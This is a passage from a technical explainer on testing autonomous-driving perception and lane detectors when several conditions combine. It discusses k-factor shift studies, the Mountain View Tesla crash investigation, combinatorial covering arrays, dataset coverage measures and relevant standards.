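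Road conditions are also hard to divide into cells. A low sun lengthens a truck's shadow and a bridge's shadow at the same time, so an engineer cannot always vary one and hold the other constant. "Truck shadow" also covers many lengths and positions, and only a few of them leave a false stripe of sunlight beside the bridge's shadow. A dataset could contain hundreds of examples with both shadows, enough to mark the cell as filled, and still have none with the false stripe.

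Lane datasets usually label the lines but not conditions such as shadows. Without condition labels, developers cannot assign a module to each condition or easily tell which combinations are missing. But the labels may not need to be perfect. In one test, Camposampiero and colleagues corrupted two labels in 10 per cent of the training images and removed the labels for two other attributes entirely. Separate networks still scored 71.1 per cent on images with unseen pairs, compared with 38.1 per cent for ResNet-50.

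In other ways roads should be easier than these tests. The laboratory tests left every example of some combinations out of training and used corruptions as severe as turning the picture on its side. Mason and colleagues point out that most real data will contain a scattered sample of combinations. Training data that never shows a bridge and a truck together probably includes trucks beside trees and vans under bridges, and a detector may learn much of what it needs from those. So it is reasonable to expect a modest loss of accuracy on most unseen pairs of road conditions, and severe failures mainly where the conditions create a new pattern or where one removes the cues the detector would use to cope with the other. No experiment described here tests that expectation on lane detectors.

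An engineer could partly check this using the four rendered versions of a scene described earlier. If the detector's representation is additive, its representation of the version with both shadows should be close to that of "bridge only" plus "truck only" minus "neither". A large discrepancy would be a reason to test that pair of shadows more thoroughly, even if the detector still reports the correct line. A small discrepancy would be reassuring only for the positions of the sun, bridge and truck that the engineer rendered.

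## Driving performance when several conditions change at once

Most of the experiments so far scored a network's output for individual images. An error in one frame may do no harm if the next frames correct it, but even a small error can take the car out of its lane if later frames add to it. To find out which happens, researchers use closed-loop testing, in which the network drives and each steering command changes what the camera records next.

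In a study published in February 2026, Mallak and Maalouf changed up to three conditions at once. They tested steering policies, which are networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle and a throttle setting without outputting lane lines. The study can therefore show whether a car stayed on course under a new combination of conditions, but not whether the network located the lane markings.

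### Five factors and k-factor shifts

The study describes each driving environment by five factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Scene | countryside, city |
| Season | spring, summer, autumn, winter |
| Weather | dry, rain, snow |
| Time | day, night |
| Other road users | cars, animals |

These values allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 environments, though some, such as snow in summer, rarely occur. A *k-factor shift* is a test environment that differs from the training environment in exactly *k* of the five factors. Most of the policies were trained on a dry summer day in the countryside with cars. For them, the same countryside at night is a one-factor shift, a city at night is a two-factor shift, and a city at night with animals is a three-factor shift. Snow in the winter countryside is also a two-factor shift, because both season and weather differ.

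The number *k* measures how many labels changed, not how much the image changed. A change from summer to autumn counts as one, and so does a change from day to night. Changes not covered by the five labels are not counted, so the double shadow would have *k* = 0 because no label covers shadows.

### Short drives through recorded roads

The policies drove in VISTA, a simulator that draws on recordings of real drives. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the software computes the simulated car's new position, finds the recorded frame nearest to it, places that frame's pixels in three-dimensional space and renders them from the car's viewpoint. The paint, wear and shadows in these images are real, whereas a simulator such as CARLA draws them.

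The method can move the camera only a short way from the recorded path, and the published pipeline has no step that turns day into night or summer into winter. A night scene presumably has to come from a night drive, which may have followed a different road.

Each test episode lasted up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. Mallak and Maalouf ran 100 episodes per environment and counted an episode as a success if no event ended it before the car completed all 200 steps. The simulator also logged infractions, such as collisions and lane departures.

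Because the drives are so short, a high success rate can still mean frequent failures. A policy with the study's best average, 88.5 per cent, would fail about once every 55 seconds if it failed at a steady rate. The scores are useful for comparing environments and networks, but they don't show that any of these policies is fit for road use.

### Success at one, two and three changes

Mallak and Maalouf trained several networks on 14 recorded drives from the same environment. One was a convolutional network, a long-established design that slides small filters across the image. Another was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. They trained both from scratch.

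Other policies used *foundation-model features*, which are image representations from the large pretrained networks DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 (BLIP-2 links an image network to a language model). The pretrained network stayed fixed, and only a small vision transformer on top of it was trained to drive.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, from scratch | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
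| Vision transformer, from scratch | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer on DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| Vision transformer on CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| Vision transformer on BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | about 2,355 ms |

The policy with BLIP-2 features and both networks trained from scratch succeeded in every episode in their training environment. With a single change, the vision transformer trained from scratch dropped 37 points, while the policy with BLIP-2 features dropped only 11.

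BLIP-2 is far too slow to steer a real car, although a simulator can wait for its output. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover about 70 metres while the network processed one image. CLIP features take about a thirty-fifth of the time and averaged 86.4 per cent over all the changed environments, only 2 points less than BLIP-2. A policy with CLIP features would still miss every other frame from a camera that takes one every 33 milliseconds. Faster hardware would shorten all these times, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

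The large gain from pretrained features is the study's strongest result, but it is weak evidence of compositional generalisation. The pretraining images probably included many cities, night scenes and snow, sometimes in combination. An environment missing from the small driving network's training data may therefore resemble images used to train the large network that supplies its features.

Giving the vision transformer the last 16 frames instead of one lowered its average over the changed environments from 57.2 to 49.2 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf describe the policies with several frames as more resilient to the first change, because the 16-frame version dropped only from 61.0 to 60.5 per cent. But it started 39 points below the single-frame version, which scored 100 per cent in the training environment. The result is a poor guide to the value of a tracker like the one described earlier,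 which combines lines that a detector has already found.

### Different environments at each level

It is tempting to conclude from the table that a vision transformer trained from scratch loses about 7 points with each change after the first. But the environments with two changes are not the environments with one change plus something extra. For the policy with BLIP-2 features, Mallak and Maalouf list the result in every environment they tested:

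| | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible environments | 8 | 24 | 34 |
| Environments tested | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| City environments among those tested | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average success, countryside | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| Average success, city | 61% | 76% | 85% |

The averages reflect both how many conditions changed and which kinds of change they were. City scenes make up a fifth of the tests with one change but two thirds of those with three. Success hardly varied with the number of changes in the countryside, and it rose with more changes in the city.

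The network trained from scratch was very likely tested in the same 15 environments, since its overall average of 57.2 per cent matches the average of the figures in the first table when they are weighted 5, 7 and 3. Its decline from 63.3 to 49.4 per cent could therefore come partly or wholly from the growing share of city scenes. Comparisons between networks are more reliable, because each network drove through the same environments.

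The averages also depend on few environments. With BLIP-2 features, success was 2.3 points higher with three changes than with two. Even if all the episodes were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points, so the increase may be due to chance. Mallak and Maalouf cite it as a sign that the effects of conditions are not additive, but the unequal mix of environments could produce the same increase even if they were additive.

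### Whether the losses add up

Looking at particular pairs of changes is a better test of additivity. Averaged over the networks, moving from countryside to city lowered performance by 31.2 points, and moving from day to night lowered it by 31.0. Both changes together lowered it by only 28.6 points, compared with the 62 expected under the additive baseline and about 52 under the multiplicative baseline.

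Averaging over networks explains some of this gap. Suppose half of the networks lost nothing to either change and the other half lost 62 points to each. The average loss would be 31 points for each change, as observed. But the multiplicative baseline would predict a combined loss of zero for the first half and 86 points for the second, which averages to 43 points instead of 52. That is still well above the observed 28.6, so the combined loss seems smaller than either baseline predicts.

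The results with BLIP-2 features concern a single network, which removes the averaging problem:

| | Countryside | City |
|---|---|---|
| Day, cars | 100.0% | 60.6% |
| Night, cars | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| Day, animals | 97.3% | 63.6% |
| Night, animals | 86.2% | 86.0% |

Night lowered success in the countryside by 8 points with cars and 11 with animals, but raised it in the city by 24 points with cars and 22 with animals. No order-preserving change of scale can remove this reversal. The city gains are about four times their standard error if the episodes were independent, though episodes from the same recorded drive probably are not.

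Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make edges clearer at night. But rain also raised success in the daytime city with cars, from 60.6 to 80.7 per cent, and streetlights are unlikely to explain that. The dry daytime drive may have followed a harder road, with sharper bends or more confusing junctions. Or the sharp shadows of buildings may have caused the policy to fail more often, since night and rain both remove direct sunlight. The data cannot separate these explanations unless the day, night and rain scenes show the same streets, and the apparent interaction between city and night may only be a difference between two roads.

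The study's main example of conditions that make each other worse combines a change from spring to summer with a change from day to night, which lowered performance by 81 points. This drop must come from a policy trained on spring drives, so it is not directly comparable with the 28.6-point drop for city and night, which comes largely from policies trained in summer. To show an interaction, we would also need the spring-trained policy's drop from spring to summer alone, which the paper's text does not include.

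If the spring policy lost 31 points from night alone, a loss of more than 50 points from the season would be enough to explain the result under the additive baseline. The multiplicative baseline would require a loss of about 72 points. Losses of that size are possible, since another policy lost 84.6 points when only the season changed, from autumn to spring. But the spring policy lost only 23 points on average after a single change, which makes a severe loss from the season alone less likely. Season and darkness plausibly made each other's effects worse here, but the published figures are not enough to establish this.

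The factors are also very coarse. "Summer" can mean high sun at noon or long shadows in the evening, and "city" can mean a wide avenue or a narrow street. Two scenes with identical labels may differ more in difficulty than two scenes that differ on three factors. Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge that the factors are coarse and say the main results still need to be checked in real driving. The choice of training environment also changed the scores considerably, which matters for how developers collect data.

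### A stop sign in bad weather

Researchers can study perception more closely by recording an object detector's output at each distance. For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drove a car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in the CARLA simulator. They ran five detectors on the images and averaged the detectors' confidence that the sign was present. The detectors had trained on ordinary photographs, not simulated images.

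For a run to count as safe, the average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. The researchers calculated that distance as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road. The result is about 26 metres on dry asphalt.

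The first set of runs varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction, each at three levels. Each combination appeared with four versions of the roadside: one with an unobstructed sign, and three in which a vehicle hid or camouflaged the sign to different degrees. That makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes. A second set of 1,056 scenes had more extreme weather and further obstacles, including trees, bushes and signs with altered colours and textures.

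Across the first set, thicker fog lowered one detector's confidence at every level of obstruction. The paper also describes individual runs:

| Scene | Confidence at the stopping distance | Distance at which confidence lastingly reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hiding the sign, clear day | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Same ambulance, rain at night | about 0 | about 12.6 m |
| Same ambulance, heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
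| Same ambulance, cloud, rain, fog and night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree partly hiding the sign, heavy rain, fog and low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun glare | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance alone made the run unsafe. Adding rain, fog and darkness delayed reliable detection by only another metre or two. This largely answers the earlier question about the run with every condition switched on. The number of conditions was a poor predictor of the result. The detectors were much more confident at the stopping distance with a tree in heavy rain and fog than with an ambulance on a clear day.

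The altered sign is closer to a case of one condition worsening another. Fog and low sun reduced confidence from 0.40 to 0.02. But the paper does not report a run with a normal sign in the same fog and light, so it is unclear how much of the loss those conditions would have caused alone. The glare run is also hard to interpret, because the paper puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting it elsewhere treats as night.

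The grid of 972 scenes contains every combination needed to calculate such interactions. The researchers used it mainly to find the most harmful conditions, and published averages and selected runs. They also scored every run against the stopping distance on dry asphalt, even in heavy rain. Their own formula gives about 51 metres on a wet road, so a detection at 30 metres would pass even though the car could not stop in time.

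A few runs with a real car showed similar delays. At 25 miles per hour, with a person partly blocking the sign, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres and detected it with high confidence only at about 13 metres. These runs had one obstruction and no bad weather, so they support the simulated result for a single condition but not for combinations.

### New scenarios and new combinations

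Poor results on unfamiliar scenes can have causes other than unfamiliar combinations. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven driving models on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. One route in each pair has a standard situation, and the other changes it but keeps the same location and traffic, so differences between roads do not affect the comparison. On the changed routes, success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent of their original value.

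Most of the 17 new kinds of scenario contain an object or require a response that was absent from the models' training, such as an elephant crossing the road or trucks blocking it completely. A few are closer to new combinations of familiar elements. In one, familiar cars stand at unfamiliar angles beside the road. Performance dropped noticeably, and two models often output the usual parking angle regardless of the car's actual angle. In another, an ordinary car takes the right of way, which only emergency vehicles did in training, and two models collided more often.

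The size of the loss depended heavily on what the car had to do. For the four strongest models, scores fell by an average of 7 per cent when an unfamiliar object called for ordinary braking, but by 54 per cent when the scene called for an unfamiliar manoeuvre. Performance fell least when the new element should not have affected the driving. A double shadow resembles these last cases, since the car should keep its lane, but a shadow may hide the lane markings, unlike a cone in the next lane.

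Not all these failures come from perception. The model PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, yet its success rate fell from 85 to 58 per cent. In one test, Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, and the model's score dropped from 100 to zero. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the cones rather than the obstruction, a problem that a better lane or object detector would not have fixed.

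### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The software is long out of date, but the case shows how much an investigation can establish when several conditions coincide.

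The barrier stood where an exit lane split off to the left. A wedge of paved road, called a gore, separated the exit lane from the car's lane. It began as a point and widened to more than 5 metres. Painted lines marked its two edges, but there were no stripes between them to show that the space was not a lane. About 6 seconds before the crash, Autopilot steered left into the gore. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead, and it accelerated towards the speed the driver had set.

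The line between the car's lane and the gore was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, and the line on the far side was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that the system had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had picked up the stronger line on the far side, or both. That would explain why the car settled in the middle of the gore as if it were a lane, but the NTSB concluded that the exact reason is not known.

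Bright sunlight was also shining towards the forward camera, from 6 degrees to the left of straight ahead and about 26 degrees above the horizon. Investigators drove the same stretch at about the same hour four days later and found only minor glare, with the lines clearly visible. This is evidence of what a person could see, but the NTSB could not determine with certainty how the sunlight affected the camera system.

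The investigators found that the lack of stripes inside the gore probably did not contribute, after Tesla told them that stripes would not have changed the behavior of the software used at the time. They attributed the steering error to the limits of the vision software. They attributed the crash to both that error and the driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game and neither braked nor steered.

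The crash involved worn paint, low sun and a confusing fork at the same time. Each condition could be present or absent, which makes eight versions of the scene, and the crash provides the outcome of only one, so it doesn't establish whether the system would have coped with any two of the conditions. Testing a version with fresh paint would mean running the same software on altered images of the same approach, but the log data that the NTSB describes cover the car's movements and the state of Autopilot, not what the camera recorded. The later drive could reproduce the sun's position but not the software's response. The report also doesn't give the number of forks with worn paint and low sun in the training data.

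In 15 days of records from the driver's morning commute, investigators found two earlier occasions when Autopilot steered left, apparently near the same gore. The driver had hands on the wheel both times and corrected the steering within 2 seconds. This is good evidence that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash, but much weaker evidence about perception, because the fork was there each time and the records do not show how the paint and light appeared to the camera.

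The investigators concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the crash cushion in front of the barrier, which another car had hit 11 days earlier, had been repaired. They based this on controlled collision tests of such cushions and on the earlier driver's survival after hitting this one at more than 75 miles per hour while it still worked. They had no comparable test of how the worn line and the sun affected the vision software.

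## Testing for combinations of conditions

An engineer who suspects that a bridge shadow and a truck shadow cause errors together can test that pair. Testing for combinations that nobody suspects is much harder, because 100 conditions form almost 5,000 pairs. Software engineers have a method for covering every pair in a small number of tests, but it is less effective for neural networks, because a network can give different results on two images with the same conditions.

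### One condition at a time

Suppose a checklist for a lane detector has three conditions, and the engineer tests each in its own scene.

| Test | Bridge shadow | Truck alongside | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |

Each of the three conditions appears in only one test, so the checklist shows 100 per cent coverage. But no test combines two conditions, so the engineer has tested none of the three possible pairs.

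Pairwise coverage can reach 75 per cent even when no test combines two conditions. The usual measure counts four cases for each pair: both conditions, neither, and each without the other. The three tests include all but the first case for every pair, and so would tests of 100 conditions one at a time. It therefore makes sense to report separately how many pairs the tests include with both conditions present.

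Published test sets often test conditions one at a time. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 camera degradations, such as rain, glare and motion blur, to ten driving clips at five levels of severity. Each of the 600 resulting clips has one added degradation, so the set contains none of the 66 possible pairs. Similarly, CULane reports separate scores for shadow and for crowded roads, and neither measures how well a detector handles a crowded road in shadow.

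The clearest measurement of what single-condition tests miss comes from outside driving. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each image in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and the wording of each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tested all 400 pairings of an image change with a text change. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but failed at least one pairing for 28.7 per cent of those questions. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8 per cent.

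Qwen2.5-VL answered only about 1 in 200 of the pairings wrongly, so its average accuracy would look excellent. But its failures were too concentrated to be explained by chance, even with 400 attempts per question. The model failed two or more pairings for 21.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 4.6 per cent if the failures had been independent and equally likely for every question. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90 per cent recurred. Each pairing combined a visual change with a textual one, so the result is only indirect evidence about two shadows.

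### Covering every pair

The usual remedy is combinatorial testing, which is based on a finding about ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a fault. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example of a fault that needs two conditions, in which the program reaches the faulty line only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300.

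Most of the recorded faults took only a few conditions to trigger. Only 109 of 342 medical-device recalls had enough detail to judge, but testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the faults in those 109. In a NASA data system, a single condition triggered 67 per cent of the faults, one or two conditions triggered 93 per cent, and three or fewer triggered 98 per cent. Some faults in web browser and server software needed more than three conditions, but none needed more than six.

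If every fault can be triggered by a combination of *t* or fewer conditions, a set of tests that includes every combination of *t* values will trigger every fault. Such a set is called a *covering array*, and this method is called *t-way testing*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though not guaranteed to find every defect. Testing only pairs requires fewer tests, but Kuhn and colleagues warn in the 2010 guide that it may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, testing pairs found over 80 per cent of some kinds of fault but only about half of others.

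Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of values. In the array below, A to J are the conditions and 1 means a condition is present.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
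| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dwyer and Stevens (2022) implement this construction in software in *Covering arrays*. The first test includes none of the conditions, and each condition appears in a different set of three of the other five tests. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of conditions appears together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair also appears without the other, and the first test has neither. Five tests would not be enough. According to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025), mathematicians know the minimum number of tests for pairs of two-valued conditions, however many conditions there are, but not for covering arrays in general.

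The number of tests grows slowly as conditions are added. The same method covers all pairs of 100 conditions in ten tests. The NIST guide gives 13 tests that cover all sets of three among ten conditions.

This efficiency comes from putting many conditions into each scene, which causes problems for road tests. Each of tests 2 to 6 contains six of the ten conditions, and the ten-test array for 100 conditions would need scenes with about 56 conditions each. Many such scenes are physically impossible. If the system fails in a possible scene with six conditions, any of their 15 pairs could be responsible. If it passes, one condition may have hidden another's effect, as when a bridge blocks the sunlight that would have cast the truck's shadow. For ten conditions, an engineer could instead count a pair as covered only when the other eight conditions are absent, which means testing each of the 45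 pairs in its own scene. That takes more tests, but the results are much easier to interpret.

### Many images with the same labels

The pressure-and-volume fault occurs whenever both conditions hold, so one test of that combination reveals it. A lane detector, however, may read the line correctly in one image with a bridge shadow and a truck shadow, and fail in another where the truck is 12 centimetres further left. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues say their method assumes that inputs in the same category should all work or all fail. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate for machine learning.

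Testing only the most severe version of each combination does not solve this. Among questions that passed all of Wan and Wang's single tests and all 25 pairings at maximum strength, 14.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4 per cent for Qwen3-VL still failed under some other pairing. A stronger setting in their tests may misspell different words from a weaker one, rather than the same words plus more. Similarly, a shadow that leaves a narrow strip of sunlight resembling a lane line may be more harmful than complete shade.

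A developer therefore needs many images of each combination. If a detector fails in a share *p* of such images, the chance that it passes *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector has no failures in 3,000 independent images, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. Testing 4,950 pairs of conditions this way takes 14.85 million images if each image counts towards only one pair. If the detector's true failure rate were 0.1 per cent in every pair, about 250 pairs would show no failures by chance. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 4,950 bounds together, the developer would need about 11,500 images per pair, or 57 million in total.

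The images must also be independent and representative of real scenes with that pair of conditions. Three thousand renderings of the same bridge, with the truck moved slightly each time, provide little evidence of how well the perception system works at other bridges.

Testing every pair on the same number of images would be wasteful, because some pairs are far more common than others. A pair that occurs in 1 frame of 500 and fails 0.1 per cent of the time causes as many failures as one that occurs in 1 frame of 50,000 and fails 10 per cent of the time. For the rarer pair, a 10 per cent bound on the failure rate is enough, and it requires only 29 images without a failure. Pairs as rare as the double shadow, at 1 frame in 500,000, still need some testing because thousands of them can add up to a substantial risk, even though this calculation would exempt each one. It would be sensible to test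 every plausible pair at least a few times and save the large samples for pairs that are common or especially dangerous, or that have already failed.

### Measuring the coverage of image datasets

Combinatorial methods can also identify which combinations a dataset lacks. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) modelled a street scene with ten features, including time of day, wet or icy road, and shadow on the road. Excluding impossible cases left 9,216 full combinations, but 21 tests covered all 321 pairs of values. The team's eight existing scenarios covered 54.5 per cent of the pairs.

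Scenes were also chosen at random to imitate driving without a plan. Twenty-one random scenes missed about 28 pairs of conditions on average, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually missed none. These figures probably overstate how well random collection would work in real driving, because the simulation appears to have made every option about equally likely. Real conditions are far less evenly spread, so even a large random sample can miss a rare pair.

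The team then analysed two real driving datasets by checking which types of object appeared together.

| Images | Types of object | Pairs of values | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training (2,307) | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation (464) | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV (10,557) | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

These percentages are high partly because one image is enough to cover a pair, and combinations in which a condition is absent also count. For example, Cityscapes has labels for bridges and trucks, so a single picture with a truck in front and a bridge in the distance would cover that pair, whether or not either cast a shadow on the road. Some of the gaps are harmless, such as those caused by labels that have the same value in every image.

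Coverage can also compare two datasets. Let *S* be the pairs of values in the training images and *T* those in the images from use. Cody and colleagues calculate the share of pairs in use that are new:

$$\frac{|T \setminus S|}{|T|}$$

where *T* ∖ *S* contains the pairs in *T* but not in *S*. They tested the idea on handwritten digits. A network trained on upright digits had to read rotated ones, and the researchers described each image by four features, such as the digit and the density of its ink. Then they separated images whose pairs of features had all appeared in training from those with at least one new pair.

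| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs seen | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 96% | 81% |
| 45 degrees | 49% | 18% |
| 90 degrees | 21% | 9% |

Images with new pairs are clearly harder, so looking for new pairs is a useful way to choose tests. But images with only familiar pairs can also be hard, and accuracy on those fell to 21 per cent. Between 15 and 90 degrees of rotation, the share of new pairs in the whole rotated set rose only from 7 to 9 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent. A coverage figure for a whole dataset can therefore miss most of a shift. The choice of features also matters, because coverage no longer correlated with errors when Cody and colleagues left out the one feature that depended strongly on rotation. A shadow dataset described only by weather and road type would probably have the same problem.

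Some coverage measures combine coverage of single conditions and coverage of pairs into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), a measure for simulated driving tests, takes a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, a test suite that covers 100 per cent of single categories and 40 per cent of pairs would score 70 per cent, which is less informative than the two separate figures.

### Searching for failures in simulation

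When tests are spread evenly across possible scenes, most of them cover scenes that the car handles easily. In simulation, a search program can target the harder ones. It starts with a few scenes, runs the driving system in each and scores how close the system came to failing. It then keeps the worst scenes, changes them slightly and repeats the process. For a lane detector, the score could be the distance between the reported line and the true one, whose exact position is available from the simulator.

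*Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) describes several programs of this kind. AsFault searches for road layouts that defeat lane keeping, AutoFuzz changes the starting points, directions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and DriveFuzz also varies factors such as weather and traffic signals. The method would suit shadows too, though none of these programs is designed specifically for them. If the false strip of sunlight between two shadows misleads the detector only when it is 10 to 15 centimetres wide, and the truck's position can vary by 1.5 metres, a random position has about a 1 in 30 chance of producing it. A search can do better if the detector's confidence in the true line falls gradually as the strip approaches that width, because it can follow the decline to the failure. If the detector fails suddenly, there is no decline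 to follow and the search may do no better than chance.

Wan and Wang compared ways to choose tests. They gave each method 25 pairings per question and counted how many of the questions with at least one failing pairing it identified.

| How the 25 pairings were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Covering array for pairs | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest changes first | 65.2% | 67.7% |
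| Pairings that most often defeated other models | 80.0% | 80.2% |

The covering arrays beat random choice but missed over 40 per cent of the vulnerable questions. They treated the type and strength of each change as four factors and covered every pair of values among them, so they can miss a failure that depends on all four. The ranking based on other models worked best, but it required hundreds of thousands of earlier test results. A company that releases new versions of a lane detector would already have such results for the old ones. It could also use the failures it finds as training data.

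Researchers have combined these approaches to test lane-related systems. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study that first ranked the factors affecting a lane detector and then generated tests to cover their combinations. *Test Scenario Design for Intelligent Driving System Ensuring Coverage and Effectiveness* applies a similar method to a lane departure warning system and prioritizes the most complex tests. Wan and Wang's results support testing difficult cases first, but not testing only those cases.

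A search for failures concentrates on bad scenes by design, so the number it finds does not show how often failures occur on the road. For the same reason, finding none in 3,000 search runs does not justify the 0.1 per cent bound, which requires independent samples from the scenes of interest. A developer therefore needs searches to find failures and independent sampling to estimate how often they occur.

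The developer must also decide whether a misplaced line counts as a failure if the car stays on course. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, test both the perception component and the whole vehicle. That seems wise, because a harmless error can still reveal a weakness that could cause a failure under a longer shadow.

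### Standards and laws

The main standards and laws for automated driving touch on combinations without setting a share of pairs that a developer must test.

ISO 34503 (2023) provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD, covering roads and their surroundings, weather and light, and other traffic. It supplies the items for a checklist, but not the combinations to test. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can arise even when no part is broken. Under it, developers look for "triggering conditions", which are features of a scene that can set off unsafe behaviour, and its definition allows for several conditions acting together. UL 4600, a US standard that Koopman helped write, calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An assessor could reasonably object if that argument covered only single conditions. All three standards are voluntary unless a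 law or contract makes them compulsory.

Laws are binding but mostly less specific about conditions. The human-driver benchmark in the new global UN rules implies that a vehicle must cope with combinations of conditions, but it does not specify how to test them. The rules bind manufacturers only in countries that put them into effect. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 binds manufacturers seeking EU approval for fully automated vehicles. It requires scenarios relevant to the vehicle's ODD and derives them by combining features of the ODD with objects and events, but it does not require every pair. In the United States, federal law has long relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. The federal crash-reporting order is also binding, but a crash report can reveal a dangerous combination only after a crash has occurred.

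European aviation guidance deals with combinations more directly. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies dataset checks from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, to simulated near-collisions. The developer first checks whether the data reflect the distribution of conditions in the ODD, then whether they are complete. The order matters because filling a gap in the distribution adds data and changes the mix of combinations, so an earlier completeness check would no longer be valid. Developers of lane detectors could use the same order without waiting for a rule to require it.

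### Incomplete lists, coarse categories and simulated shadows

A combinatorial test can only combine the conditions on its list, so one way to improve it is to build the list more systematically. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* presents CV-HAZOP, a checklist of more than 1,000 visual hazards produced through a formal risk analysis. Such a list makes omissions less likely, but 1,000 conditions form 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair with 3,000 images would require about 1.5 billion images. The list could also still omit a hazard that none of the analysts imagined, so road driving remains necessary as a source of new conditions, even if it is a slow way to test known ones.

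Coarse categories are a more serious problem for shadows, whose exact position can decide whether a detector fails. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the objection that combinatorial testing lacks a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. Allowing ten positions for each of two shadows would help, but it turns one combination into 100. *CIT4DNN* replaces named conditions with combinations of features that a generative model has learned from images. These features can capture variations that no one has named. But a model trained on images without double shadows may not generate them realistically, and an engineer may struggle to say what a learned feature represents.

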